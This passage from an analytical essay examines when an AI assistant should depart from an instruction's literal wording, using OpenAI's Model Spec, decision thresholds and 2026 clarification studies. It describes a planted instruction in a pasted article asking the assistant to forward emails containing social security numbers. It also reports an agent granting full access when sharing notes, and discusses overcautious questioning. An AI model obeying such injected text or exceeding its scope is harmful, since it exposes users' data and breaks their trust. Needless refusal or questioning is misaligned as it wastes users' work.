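# When an AI assistant should depart from the literal wording of an instruction: stakes, reversibility and confidence

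## The proposal and the choices it governs

People often give an AI assistant instructions that differ slightly from what they want. An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that answers requests and, increasingly, takes actions such as editing files, sending messages and booking travel. When the wording of a request differs from its likely purpose, the assistant has to follow one or the other, or put off the choice. A common proposal makes the choice depend on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how sure the assistant is of what the person meant.

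Suppose a user types "delete everything in the folder called old". Most of the files in the folder have not changed for years, but one is dated today. The literal wording of an instruction is what its words mean in their ordinary sense, without any guesses about purpose. Here the literal wording covers the recent file, because the user said "everything". But a person who names a folder "old" probably regards its contents as finished with, and a file dated today does not look finished with. The user may have saved it there by accident, or may have opened it to copy out a paragraph and now want it gone, or a backup program may have changed the date. These explanations support different readings, where a reading is one candidate account of what the person wants done. Only two readings matter for deciding what to do: delete everything, or delete everything except that file.

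A second user types "delete the drafts". Three documents in the working folder have "draft" in their names, and the word processor has kept autosaved copies of them elsewhere. The assistant suspects that the user wants the copies deleted too, since few people who clear out their drafts want to keep duplicates. It may well be right, but the user may be counting on the copies as backups, in which case deleting them would be a serious mistake.

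An assistant departs from an instruction when it acts on a reading different from the literal wording. Sparing the recent file would be a narrowing departure, because the assistant does less than the words say, and deleting the autosaved copies would be a widening departure, because it does more. The user can easily delete a file that was wrongly spared, but wrongly deleted copies may be gone for good. Following the literal wording is therefore careful in the case of the drafts and risky in the case of the folder, where the literal act is the destructive one. Narrowing is safer in these cases because the task is deletion, but it can be riskier in other tasks. For example, an assistant that has to revoke the passwords of everyone who has left a company may leave an intruder with access if it spares an account because it shows recent activity.

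Sometimes the literal wording does not settle what the assistant should do. An autosaved copy of a draft is arguably a draft, in which case deleting it is not a departure from the wording. Many everyday requests are underspecified, leaving open what to do, which object to do it to, or how far to go. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document in which the maker of ChatGPT describes how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. The wording left the matter open and the assistant chose a terrible reading, so it would be odd to call it too literal.

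OpenAI classifies the desktop case under "misaligned goals", a category that includes misunderstandings of the task. It separates this risk from execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly, and from harmful instructions, where the request itself is the problem. The proposal covers only misunderstandings, so it does not apply when an assistant refuses to help with a crime, since that refusal is not an interpretation of the wording.

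### What an assistant can do

Following the words and departing from them are two choices out of at least five.

| Choice | "Delete everything in the folder called old" | "Delete the drafts" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | Delete every file, including today's | Delete the three documents with "draft" in their names |
| Depart | Delete every file except today's | Delete the three documents and the autosaved copies |
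| Take a safer version of the action | Move every file to a trash folder that keeps them for a month | Move the documents and the copies to the same trash folder |
| Ask | Ask whether the file edited today should go too | Ask whether the autosaved copies should go too |
| Stop | Delete nothing and report the problem | Delete nothing and report the problem |

An assistant can combine these choices. With the old folder, the obvious course is to delete the files nobody would dispute deleting and ask about the remaining one, so that most of the work is done before the user has to answer anything.

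The safer version, moving files to a trash folder, does not fully solve the problem. It serves both readings for as long as the folder keeps the files, but a user who needed the disk space still doesn't have it, and a user who wanted confidential papers destroyed now has them in a second location. Because a trashed file is also not quite a deleted file, the safer version is itself a small departure from the instruction, and the assistant should tell the user about it.

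Asking takes the user's time and attention, and it only works if the user is there to answer. An assistant working on a long task overnight may have nobody to ask until morning. The remaining cautious choice is to stop, but stopping partway can also do harm. A half-moved database, or a trip with an outbound flight and no return, can be worse than the result of completing the task under either reading of the instruction.

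### The three conditions

The proposal is that an assistant may depart from the literal wording of an instruction without asking when a mistake would do little harm, could be undone, and is unlikely. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant should follow the literal wording or ask. Together, the three conditions determine the assistant's interpretive license, meaning how far it may depart from the wording on its own authority.

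Stakes, reversibility and confidence all come in degrees. A mistake is low-stakes when acting on the wrong reading leaves the person little worse off than acting on the right one would have. Reversibility depends on how fully and quickly someone can undo the effects, and on who bears the burden of undoing them. Confidence is the probability the assistant assigns to the reading that departs from the literal wording.

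The proposal lets the assistant use its judgment on small matters, where a wrong guess does little damage, and requires it to follow the wording or ask the user on large ones. The case for it rests on the problems with two simpler rules. If the assistant always follows the literal wording, it will delete a file its user was working on an hour ago whenever the wording covers that file. An assistant that always follows its own idea of the instruction's purpose is hard to predict, and the user cannot control it by wording instructions more carefully.

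The proposal has two apparent difficulties. First, the assistant itself estimates all three quantities, and an assistant that has misunderstood a request may well have misjudged the harm from misunderstanding it too. If it wrongly takes the autosaved copies for clutter, it will also think that losing them does little harm. Second, the proposal treats "the words or a question" as equally safe fallbacks, which they are not in the case of the old folder. An assistant with only modest confidence that the recent file is there by mistake fails the third condition, and if it then follows the words, it destroys the file. A sensible version of the rule has to compare the damage from wrongly departing from the words with the damage from wrongly following them, as the threshold formulas of decision theory do.

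### The Model Spec on letter and spirit

OpenAI's Model Spec contains the fullest official statement of the proposal. OpenAI added the parts on acting in the world in September 2025, after releasing an agent version of ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* compared the assistant to a consultant working for a client under a written scope of work. The edition of 27 October 2025 includes the full clauses and gives each principle an authority level. OpenAI reserves the highest level, "root", for rules that neither developers nor users can override, and the clauses on letter and spirit, on scope and on side effects were all at that level in that edition.

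Under the clause on letter and spirit, the assistant should consider an instruction's literal wording together with its underlying intent, using context, background knowledge and, where available, the user's history. OpenAI also treats an instruction as inapplicable if the assistant suspects that the instruction is mistaken. This gives the assistant broad latitude, but OpenAI bars it from pursuing goals in ways that are not "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user describes a quarrel with a peer, the assistant can advise the user on how to approach the peer, but it may never write to the peer itself.

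This limit is stricter than the three conditions. OpenAI rules out even a short friendly message because the user did not ask for it, although the message might do little harm and the assistant might be nearly certain that the user wants the quarrel over. The case of the autosaved copies is less clear, but it is hard to argue that "delete the drafts" logically dictates deleting the copies too, so under this clause the assistant should probably leave them or ask.

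For requests whose intent is unclear, OpenAI separates conversation from action. In conversation, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. In one worked example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The user may be an adult trying out the software or a parent with a child listening. OpenAI prefers a reply that suits both, saying that some people believe and some do not, and that what matters is the surprise under the pillow in the morning. The assistant then doesn't have to choose between readings, which is often possible in conversation but seldom when the question is whether to delete a file.

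When the assistant takes actions and cannot tell what the user is after, OpenAI wants it to be careful and to minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. That phrase covers stakes, reversibility and confidence. "Costs" refers to how much harm a mistake would do, and "irreversible" refers to whether it can be undone. "Expected" brings in confidence, because in probability theory an expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

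But the phrase states a different rule from the plain proposal, which sets three separate tests and withdraws the license if any one fails. An expected cost is a single quantity in which a low probability can offset a large loss, so an assistant that minimizes it may accept a small risk of permanent damage that the three tests would forbid. The phrase also leaves out reversible harm. If an assistant misfiles a user's documents every day, the only irreversible harm is the time the user spends putting them back.

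OpenAI says an assistant should take special care when an instruction does not fit what it otherwise believes the user wants, when the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or misremembering something, and when the instruction's origin is uncertain. In all three situations, the assistant should lean toward asking before it does anything potentially harmful. The file in the old folder fits the first situation, and perhaps the second.

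In the worked example for the third situation, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help writing an email that summarizes it for colleagues. The last line of the article asks the reader to search the mailbox for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward any matches to an outside address. OpenAI approves of an assistant that drafts the summary, forwards nothing, and asks whether the user meant to include that line as an instruction. This is a narrowing departure combined with a question. It is also an easy case, since forwarding the emails would be harmful and permanent, and almost nobody would want it.

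### An agreed scope, with no exceptions

A separate clause deals with tasks that have many steps, such as booking a trip or coordinating a software release. OpenAI grants that an assistant cannot stop for confirmation at every step, so it requires a scope of autonomy, a shared understanding with the user of what the assistant may do before asking for approval again. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (money, time, access to data), and when the assistant must pause. Sometimes the product fixes the scope in advance. If a user has switched on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, it can edit the code straight away.

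In other cases the assistant negotiates the scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London on March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transportation, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. The approved reply restates the plan and asks whether it sounds right before booking anything. Some of the restated details come from the user or follow from the dates, such as the three hotel nights. The assistant added others, including a preference for non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations.

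The user in this example has explicitly given permission, so on a literal reading the assistant could start booking at once. OpenAI still has it pause because the permission didn't include anything about price, and a wrong guess about price would be expensive. One question at the start covers every later booking. Telling the user which details the assistant has filled in, called assumption disclosure, also makes the question quick to answer, because striking out "non-stop" takes less effort than writing a specification from scratch.

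Once the two sides have agreed on a scope, the assistant must keep strictly to it. OpenAI writes that "no exceptions apply", even when going outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. The assistant can point out that a wider scope would give a better result and ask for one, but it can't widen the scope itself. If the hotel near Canary Wharf is full and a much better one in Greenwich would push the total over budget to $4,050, the assistant has to ask the user first, however sure it is of the answer.

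OpenAI also recommends recording scopes in a semi-structured form, with fields such as permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce them. Every scope needs a timer after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new one. Any sub-agents, meaning other AI systems that the assistant gives part of the work to, operate under the same limits. OpenAI warns against making scopes too narrow, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of confirming everything, which would make the confirmations useless as a safeguard.

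The strictness is appealing because the assistant may not exceed the scope however confident it is, and its confidence may be mistaken. But even an assistant that never departs from the agreement has to decide what it means, such as whether "ground transportation" in London includes a rental car, or whether a budget of $4,000 includes the deposit that a hotel holds and later returns. In the release note of September 2025, OpenAI also allowed that the user's agreement could be "explicit or implicit", and the assistant has to infer an implicit agreement. The clause is most useful where the limits are explicit and a program can check them, as with a maximum cost or a list of tools.

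### Side effects and the email clean-up

Even within the scope, the assistant should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action proportionate to the objective. OpenAI lists buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and widening permissions on a system as side effects. The assistant should tailor its actions narrowly and avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI defines as unexpected, lasting, negative outcomes of actions that the user might not have meant to be in scope.

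This clause adds two details to the plain proposal. OpenAI prefers actions that the assistant can reverse by itself over actions that the user would have to work to reverse. And when an irreversible step is unavoidable, the assistant should back up the current state, try a dry run first, and keep a clear record of what it did and how to reverse or soften it. The assistant therefore has partial control over reversibility. If it copies the old folder to another disk before deleting anything, it changes which of the three conditions hold.

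In the email example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters the user does not read and to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the approved reply, the assistant says that mistakes in either step could be hard to undo. It offers to list unopened newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, and asks whether the user agrees. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant begins without showing a list or checking borderline cases.

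The obedient reply is the violation here because the assistant can't be sure which emails the user would want to keep. The user clearly wants fewer newsletters and promotions, but the request calls for hundreds of small judgments. The user may never open a newsletter but still read its subject lines every morning. A promotional email may contain an airline voucher. The phrase "old promotional emails from the last 6 months" is also slightly puzzling, since mail from the last six months is not very old. An assistant can be almost certain of the general purpose and still be wrong about some of the messages, and in a bulk deletion the errors add up.

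A user could fairly complain that the request was clear and that the reply is fussy. OpenAI partly accepts this complaint. In a neighboring clause, it tells the assistant to assume that users have the goals of an average, reasonable person and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". When uncertainty remains and asking is not practical, the side-effects clause permits reasonable assumptions, so long as the result would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and carries no significant risk that the user has not approved. Archiving easily meets these conditions. Unsubscribing is harder to defend, because the user may not notice for months that a newsletter has stopped.

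### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. The December 2025 revision mainly added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt with teenagers, false premises in questions and the limits of the model's abilities. The revision of 29 October 2026 went further and put faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models which take more consequential actions must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand human intentions, while remaining faithful to those intentions and to human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition also has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view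 of what people want.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old and reports that the discussion of letter and spirit is longer and now warns against both extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise the point and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. For the confidence condition, this means that OpenAI does not accept even a very good forecast as a substitute for consent.

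OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but he also passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. A user-level principle gives way only to explicit instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that such defaults should not drift because of a vague impression of what the user would like. In the email clean-up, the assistant could therefore drop the checks if the user wrote "delete them permanently, no need to check with me", but not if the user merely seemed impatient.

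Mowshowitz complains mainly that many examples in the new edition have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The same complaint applies to some older examples, such as the request for social security numbers in a stranger's text, where nearly every consideration points the same way. The file in the old folder is a harder case, because the user did write "everything" and may have meant it.

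### Guidance without numbers

In the same March 2026 explanation, OpenAI describes its guidance on side effects as a decision rubric, a list of considerations that helps a model choose consistently in gray areas "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". The model is to minimize irreversible actions, keep actions proportionate, reduce bad surprises and favor reversible approaches, while balancing these considerations against other aims, such as finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI also compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill it out.

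Designers of ordinary software had reached a simpler version years earlier. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published eighteen *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. The tenth advises that a system uncertain about a user's goals should either disambiguate, usually by asking, or gracefully scale back what it does. Those are two of the five choices, asking and taking a safer version. The guideline makes them depend only on uncertainty, not on how much harm a mistake would do or whether anyone could undo it. An assistant that followed it literally would ask about the font of a heading as readily as about deleting an archive, if it were equally unsure about both.

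Neither company gives numbers for any of this. The figures in the London example are the terms of one imaginary agreement. OpenAI does not state how probable a reading must be before the assistant may act on it, how large a loss is too large, or how much of a user's time a question may take up. There is a decent reason to leave these figures out, since the right ones differ between a holiday photo and a payroll file. But if an assistant dealing with the old folder asks about the recent file when there is a one in five chance that the user wants it kept, and doesn't ask when the chance is one in fifty, it has a threshold somewhere in between, whether or not anyone chose it. Two developers could both follow OpenAI's clauses in good faith and build assistants with very different thresholds, and the wording of the clauses would not show which developer was wrong.

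## The decision rule for following the words, departing or asking

OpenAI doesn't state a threshold for acting on a reading, but anyone who puts numbers on how bad each outcome would be can calculate one. The simplest case is an instruction with two readings, the literal one and one that departs from it. Let p be the assistant's confidence in the departing reading, so that the literal reading has probability 1 − p.

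The assistant can make two mistakes. It can depart from the words when the user meant them literally, which leaves the user worse off by c_D, the loss from a wrong departure. Or it can follow the words when the user meant something else, which leaves the user worse off by c_L, the loss from wrong literalism. Both losses are measured against the outcome of acting on the right reading, so acting on the right reading has zero loss. Asking leaves the user worse off by k, which covers their time and attention and any delay. For now, suppose that the user always answers, and answers correctly.

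The expected costs are then:

- (1 − p)c_D for departing, since the departure is wrong with probability 1 − p
- p·c_L for following the words
- k for asking, whatever the user meant

The assistant should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Departing is better than following the words when (1 − p)c_D is less than p·c_L. Adding p·c_D to both sides gives c_D < p(c_D + c_L), so p must exceed c_D/(c_D + c_L). Departing is better than asking when (1 − p)c_D is less than k, which means that p exceeds 1 − k/c_D. Following the words is better than asking when p is below k/c_L.

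Asking is therefore the best choice when p is between k/c_L and 1 − k/c_D. This range exists only if k is below c_D·c_L/(c_D + c_L). If k is higher, asking is not justified however unsure the assistant is, and it should decide whether to follow the words or depart from them by comparing p with c_D/(c_D + c_L).

The choice between departing and following the words depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two possible mistakes. If both losses are a hundred times larger, the threshold for departing stays the same. Their absolute size determines whether asking is worthwhile. Suppose k is 0.5 and the two mistakes are equally bad. If each mistake has a loss of 0.8, the assistant should never ask and should go with the likelier reading. If each has a loss of 10, it should ask whenever p lies between 0.05 and 0.95. The plain proposal is therefore right to give an assistant more freedom when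 little is at stake, but the reason is that asking isn't worth the trouble.

### The two folders in numbers

For the old folder and the drafts, we can count the nuisance of deleting a leftover file by hand as one unit. Losing an hour's work or a set of backups might then count as 50 units, and a quick question as half a unit. These figures are invented but not unreasonable.

| | "Delete everything in the folder called old" | "Delete the drafts" |
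|---|---|---|
| Departure | Spare today's file | Delete the autosaved copies too |
| Cost of a wrong departure (c_D) | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of wrong literalism (c_L) | 50 | 1 |
| Cost of asking (k) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follow the words | p below 0.01 | p below 0.5 |
| Ask | p from 0.01 to 0.5 | p from 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Depart | p above 0.5 | p above 0.99 |
| Threshold for departing if nobody can answer | About 0.02 | About 0.98 |

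With the same weights on the possible outcomes and on asking a question, an assistant that is 60% sure of its reading should spare the recent file without asking but ask before touching the autosaved copies, so confidence alone doesn't settle either case.

The old folder example also shows that following the literal wording is not always the cautious choice. Suppose the user is asleep and the assistant thinks there is a one in ten chance that they want the recent file kept. Deleting it has an expected loss of 5 units, and sparing it has an expected loss of 0.9. The assistant should spare the file, even though nine times in ten the user will have wanted it gone. The plain proposal would forbid this departure because it is likely to be a mistake, but how cautious an act is depends on how much is lost if it is wrong.

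### Horvitz and the medical thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out this kind of rule for software that guesses what its user wants. His test program at Microsoft, LookOut, used a text classifier to estimate the probability that a user who had just opened an email would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a tentative appointment.

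Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user has the goal or doesn't. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user has the goal, and they cross at a threshold he called p*. This threshold equals c_D/(c_D + c_L), where c_D is what the user loses when the program takes an unwanted action and c_L is what the user loses when it fails to take a wanted one. Adding a line for asking the user splits p* into two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

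The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for somebody deep in other work, so the program needs more confidence before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so the threshold is lower. Horvitz also let the penalty for asking a question depend on whether the user has the goal, whereas the calculation above uses a single k. This difference may matter for the old folder, because a user who meant "everything" will find the question more irritating than one who had forgotten about the file.

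When LookOut does nothing, the user still has an ordinary calendar and can schedule the meeting by hand, but in the folder cases, an assistant that declines to depart from "delete everything" carries out a deletion. The algebra is the same, but the intuition that it is safe not to act on a guess doesn't carry over.

Doctors had a similar rule before Horvitz. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician withholds treatment below the testing threshold, treats without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and tests first in between. A test corresponds to a clarifying question, except that some tests can injure the patient.

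### What an answer is worth

The asking threshold is based on value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value is easy to compute when there are two readings and the answer is reliable. Without an answer, the assistant chooses the reading with the smaller expected loss, either p·c_L or (1 − p)c_D. An answer removes that loss, so its value equals the loss, and the assistant should ask if this value exceeds k.

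An answer is worth most at p = c_D/(c_D + c_L), where the two guesses are equally bad. Its value there is c_D·c_L/(c_D + c_L), so no question can be worth more than that. For the old folder, the peak is at about 0.02, where an answer is worth 0.98 units. At p = 0.5, where both readings are equally likely, an answer is worth only 0.5, which equals the loss from asking. An assistant that asked whenever it was most uncertain would therefore ask at the wrong times.

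Some developers build assistants that keep asking questions until their confidence passes a set level. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with a method that estimates how much a question would help. The assistant writes down several hypotheses about what the user wants, weights them, and simulates how the user would reply under each one. It then estimates how much the reply would improve its final response, and asks only if the gain outweighs the burden of asking. In a test with a small model from Meta, in which simulated users put ambiguous factual questions, this method scored slightly higher for correctness than the confidence rule (0.537 against 0.522, on a scale from 0 to 1) and asked about half as many questions (1.9 per query against 3.9).

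Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also restate the well-known theorem that, setting aside the burden of asking, a reply can't make the decision worse on average if the assistant updates its beliefs correctly and has the same options open afterwards. The theorem holds because the expected result of any fixed action is a straight-line function of the assistant's beliefs. The expected result of the best action is the maximum of several such lines, which bends upward, so its average over the possible replies is at least its value at the present belief. Asking improves the expected result only when some possible reply would change what the assistant does, so the assistant has no reason to ask if it would spare the recent file whatever the user said.

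*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases a test of assistants on this point. Each task is an optimization problem with some facts missing from the request and the records. A human operator holds those facts, and a program that solves the problem computes how much worse the plan can turn out if a given fact stays hidden. The benchmark includes control cases where the hidden fact doesn't change the best plan. An assistant that asks about everything wastes questions on these cases, though a score for thoroughness might have rewarded those questions.

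In another comparison, Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Value of Information*, 2026) tested two models from 2025 on four kinds of task: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. With the value-of-information rule, the models kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped them. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

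The rule did badly when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the guessing and diagnosis games with Google's model, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. The rule permits a question only if its estimated value exceeds the penalty, so the model's estimates of what its questions would gain must have been too high in those games. This weakness would be worst with a busy user.

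An assistant can also learn after acting, if the user can easily correct it. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, at the most generous setting for message length, allowing corrections reduced the assistant's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per query, with an average of 1.3 corrections. Easy correction lowers both c_D and c_L, which lowers the most that any question can be worth. A user can correct an answer about a film or restore a file from a trash folder, but can't recover a permanently deleted file.

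### When the user may answer wrongly

Users misread questions, or click "yes" to dismiss them. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) extends the rule to cover such wrong answers. It considers an assistant that remembers its user's preferences and must decide whether a statement that contradicts its memory is a real change of mind or text planted by an attacker. The assistant may ask the user. If answers are wrong at a rate ε and both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1, it should ask when its chance of error without asking is greater than ε plus the loss assigned to the question itself.

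In the folder cases, one mistake does more harm than the other. If the user's answer is wrong with probability ε and the assistant follows it, asking has an expected loss of k + ε[p·c_L + (1 − p)c_D]. Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong. The range of p in which the assistant should ask then shrinks from 0.01–0.5 to about 0.012–0.13 for the old folder, and from 0.5–0.99 to about 0.87–0.988 for the drafts. If there is a one in five chance that the user wants the recent file kept, asking now has an expected loss of 1.04 units, compared with 0.8 for sparing the file. The assistant does better to leave the file alone and say so, because one careless "yes" in twenty would destroy too much work.

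A confirmation prompt protects the file only if the user reads it, though people tend to regard showing one as the responsible thing to do.

Hossain and colleagues note that an assistant could weigh the user's answer against its prior belief instead of simply obeying it. With two readings and one yes-or-no question, this doesn't change when the assistant should ask, because there is no point in asking if it would overrule the answer. They also acknowledge that their theorem assumes a level of accuracy for the answers, so it provides no evidence about real users.

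A dismissive reply to a question does less damage than a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested simulated users who gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess," one time in five. Their assistant did not account for such replies, but it still had the highest correctness of the methods tested when its first answer was final. If one question in five gets no useful answer, the assistant falls back on its best guess in those cases, and the asking range for the old folder shrinks only to 0.0125–0.375.

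Medical tests have the same problem, and doctors describe it with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out how both thresholds depend on these rates. Users probably approve deletions wrongly more often than they refuse them wrongly, and if so, an assistant needs the same distinction. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, adds that the standard formulas treat a test result as a yes or no, which leads to too little testing when the result is a matter of degree. Users' answers are often a matter of degree too. "Yes, I suppose so" should move an assistant less than "yes, all of it, I have copies", and an assistant that can tell such answers apart learns more by asking than the formulas above allow.

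### An action that serves both readings

The same calculation can include the safer version of the action, moving the whole old folder to a trash folder for a month. Suppose this carries a loss of 0.2 units if the user meant everything, because the disk stays full, and 0.4 if the user wanted to keep the recent file, because somebody has to find and restore it. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p, which is always below the 0.5 loss from asking, so asking is never the best option. The assistant should delete outright if p is below about 0.004, use the trash folder up to about 0.67, and spare the file above that.

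*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for any number of options. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against p. The best option at any p is the one with the highest line there, and an option whose line is never highest can be ignored. Which options can be ignored depends on the case. If the old folder holds confidential papers that have to be destroyed, leaving them all in the trash might lose 5 units under either reading. Using the trash folder is then never the best option, and asking is again best for some values of p.

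Horvitz's LookOut program did a modest form of this. If it couldn't work out which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, which in the folder cases would mean deleting the undisputed files and leaving the doubtful one.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, covered several readings of a question in one reply without being told to. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions. When it was allowed some reasoning first, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. However, the scoring did not penalize length, and a reader who wanted one name had to find it in a list.

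Tang and colleagues also distinguish options that have large downsides from options the user has not authorized. They remove unauthorized actions before comparing options, so no expected benefit, however large, can make them eligible. On this view, the thresholds apply only to actions the assistant is allowed to take, which fits OpenAI's strict treatment of an agreed scope. An assistant without permission to delete backups should leave the autosaved copies alone even at p = 0.999, though it may still ask.

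### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The obvious objection to this rule is that nobody has the numbers it requires. Users don't state how they weigh an hour of their work against the nuisance of a question, and an assistant that reports a probability of 0.2 may have little basis for that number. Medicine has had a version of the rule since 1975, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is still no consensus on how to determine the threshold for treatment, despite repeated attempts to measure it.

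Doctors nevertheless decide when to treat by weighing the harms intuitively, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes. They may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. Though rough, these judgments put the two thresholds at opposite ends of the scale, as the folder examples do.

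Suppose the assistant in the old folder example knows only that losing the recent file would be between ten and a thousand times as bad as leaving it there by mistake. If nobody can answer a question, the assistant should spare the file when the probability that the user wants it kept is above a threshold, which lies between about 0.001 and 0.09. If that probability is above 0.09, the assistant can rule out deletion without more exact figures. It still has to choose between asking and sparing the file, but the wrong choice is at most half a unit worse than the right one.

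The same range of losses is less decisive for the drafts, because it puts the threshold for deleting the copies without asking anywhere between 0.95 and 0.9995. An assistant that is 80% sure should clearly ask, but one that is 99.5% sure could be above or below the threshold. If the assistant's confidence is 0.995 and the true figure is 0.9, deleting the copies has an expected loss of 5 units instead of the 0.25 it calculated. Order-of-magnitude estimates are too rough when the threshold is this close to certainty, so the assistant should ask unless it has good grounds for such extreme confidence.

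Errors in the probability and the cost may also occur together. *The threshold model revisited*, which discusses the medical rule, distinguishes cases in which probabilities and utilities are independent from cases in which they are not. An assistant that mistakes the autosaved copies for clutter may set p at 0.95 and the cost of wrongly deleting them at 2. With these figures, its threshold for departing without asking is 0.75, so it should delete them. If p is really 0.7 and the cost is really 50, it should ask. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the same misunderstanding produced both numbers.

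Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for guessing animals, but the rule still generally performed about as well as tuned alternatives. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had set the value of a right answer and the penalty for asking a question. The models had to estimate what the user wanted, but not how much harm a mistake would do.

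A developer can skip the estimates and set the thresholds directly, as Horvitz allowed LookOut's designers and users to do. He noted that such thresholds still imply a judgment about how bad each outcome is. Suppose an assistant asks before deleting the recent file when there is a one in five chance that the user wants to keep it, but deletes it without asking when the chance is one in fifty. It is treating the loss of the file as somewhere between 5 and 50 times as bad as a question. A user with an afternoon's work in the file could reasonably say that this range is too low.

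## Stakes: the importance of an action and the cost of misreading the request

The losses in the decision rule, c_D and c_L, cover only the damage from acting on the wrong reading. People often call this damage "the stakes", but they also use that word for the importance of the action itself, and an action can be very important even when the request is very hard to misread.

The stakes of an action are how much good or harm it can do, whether or not the assistant understood the request. Suppose someone buying a house writes, "Pay the $200,000 deposit to the lawyer's account I saved yesterday." The stakes are high, but the user saved only one account yesterday and owes only one deposit, so the assistant has little to interpret. It may have to choose between labeling the payment "deposit" and "house deposit", but the wrong label would do no damage. The cost of misreading the request is therefore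 close to zero.

Suppose a manager writes, "Send Sam the notes from this morning," and the address book lists two Sams. One is a colleague who attended the morning's meeting, and the other is an employee whose dismissal was discussed there. Sending notes is usually routine, but sending these to the wrong Sam could do serious harm.

| | Low misreading cost | High misreading cost |
|---|---|---|
| The action looks important | Pay $200,000 to the only account that fits, with just the label left open | "Delete the old customer database", when there are two and one holds the current orders |
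| The action looks routine | "Make the heading blue", when either of two blues would do | "Send Sam the notes from this morning", when the notes are about one of the two Sams |

The message to Sam has higher stakes than it appears to, because sending the notes to the colleague can do little harm but sending them to the employee can do a lot. An assistant will overlook this if it judges the stakes by the type of action, since "sending notes" describes both.

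*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, describes a similar mistake. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to share notes with someone the user hardly knew. The instruction did not specify a level of access, and the agent left the sharing menu on its default, "Full Access". Sharing notes is a small matter, but giving an acquaintance full control of them, rather than just letting them read the notes, may not be.

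### Which safeguards depend on which quantity

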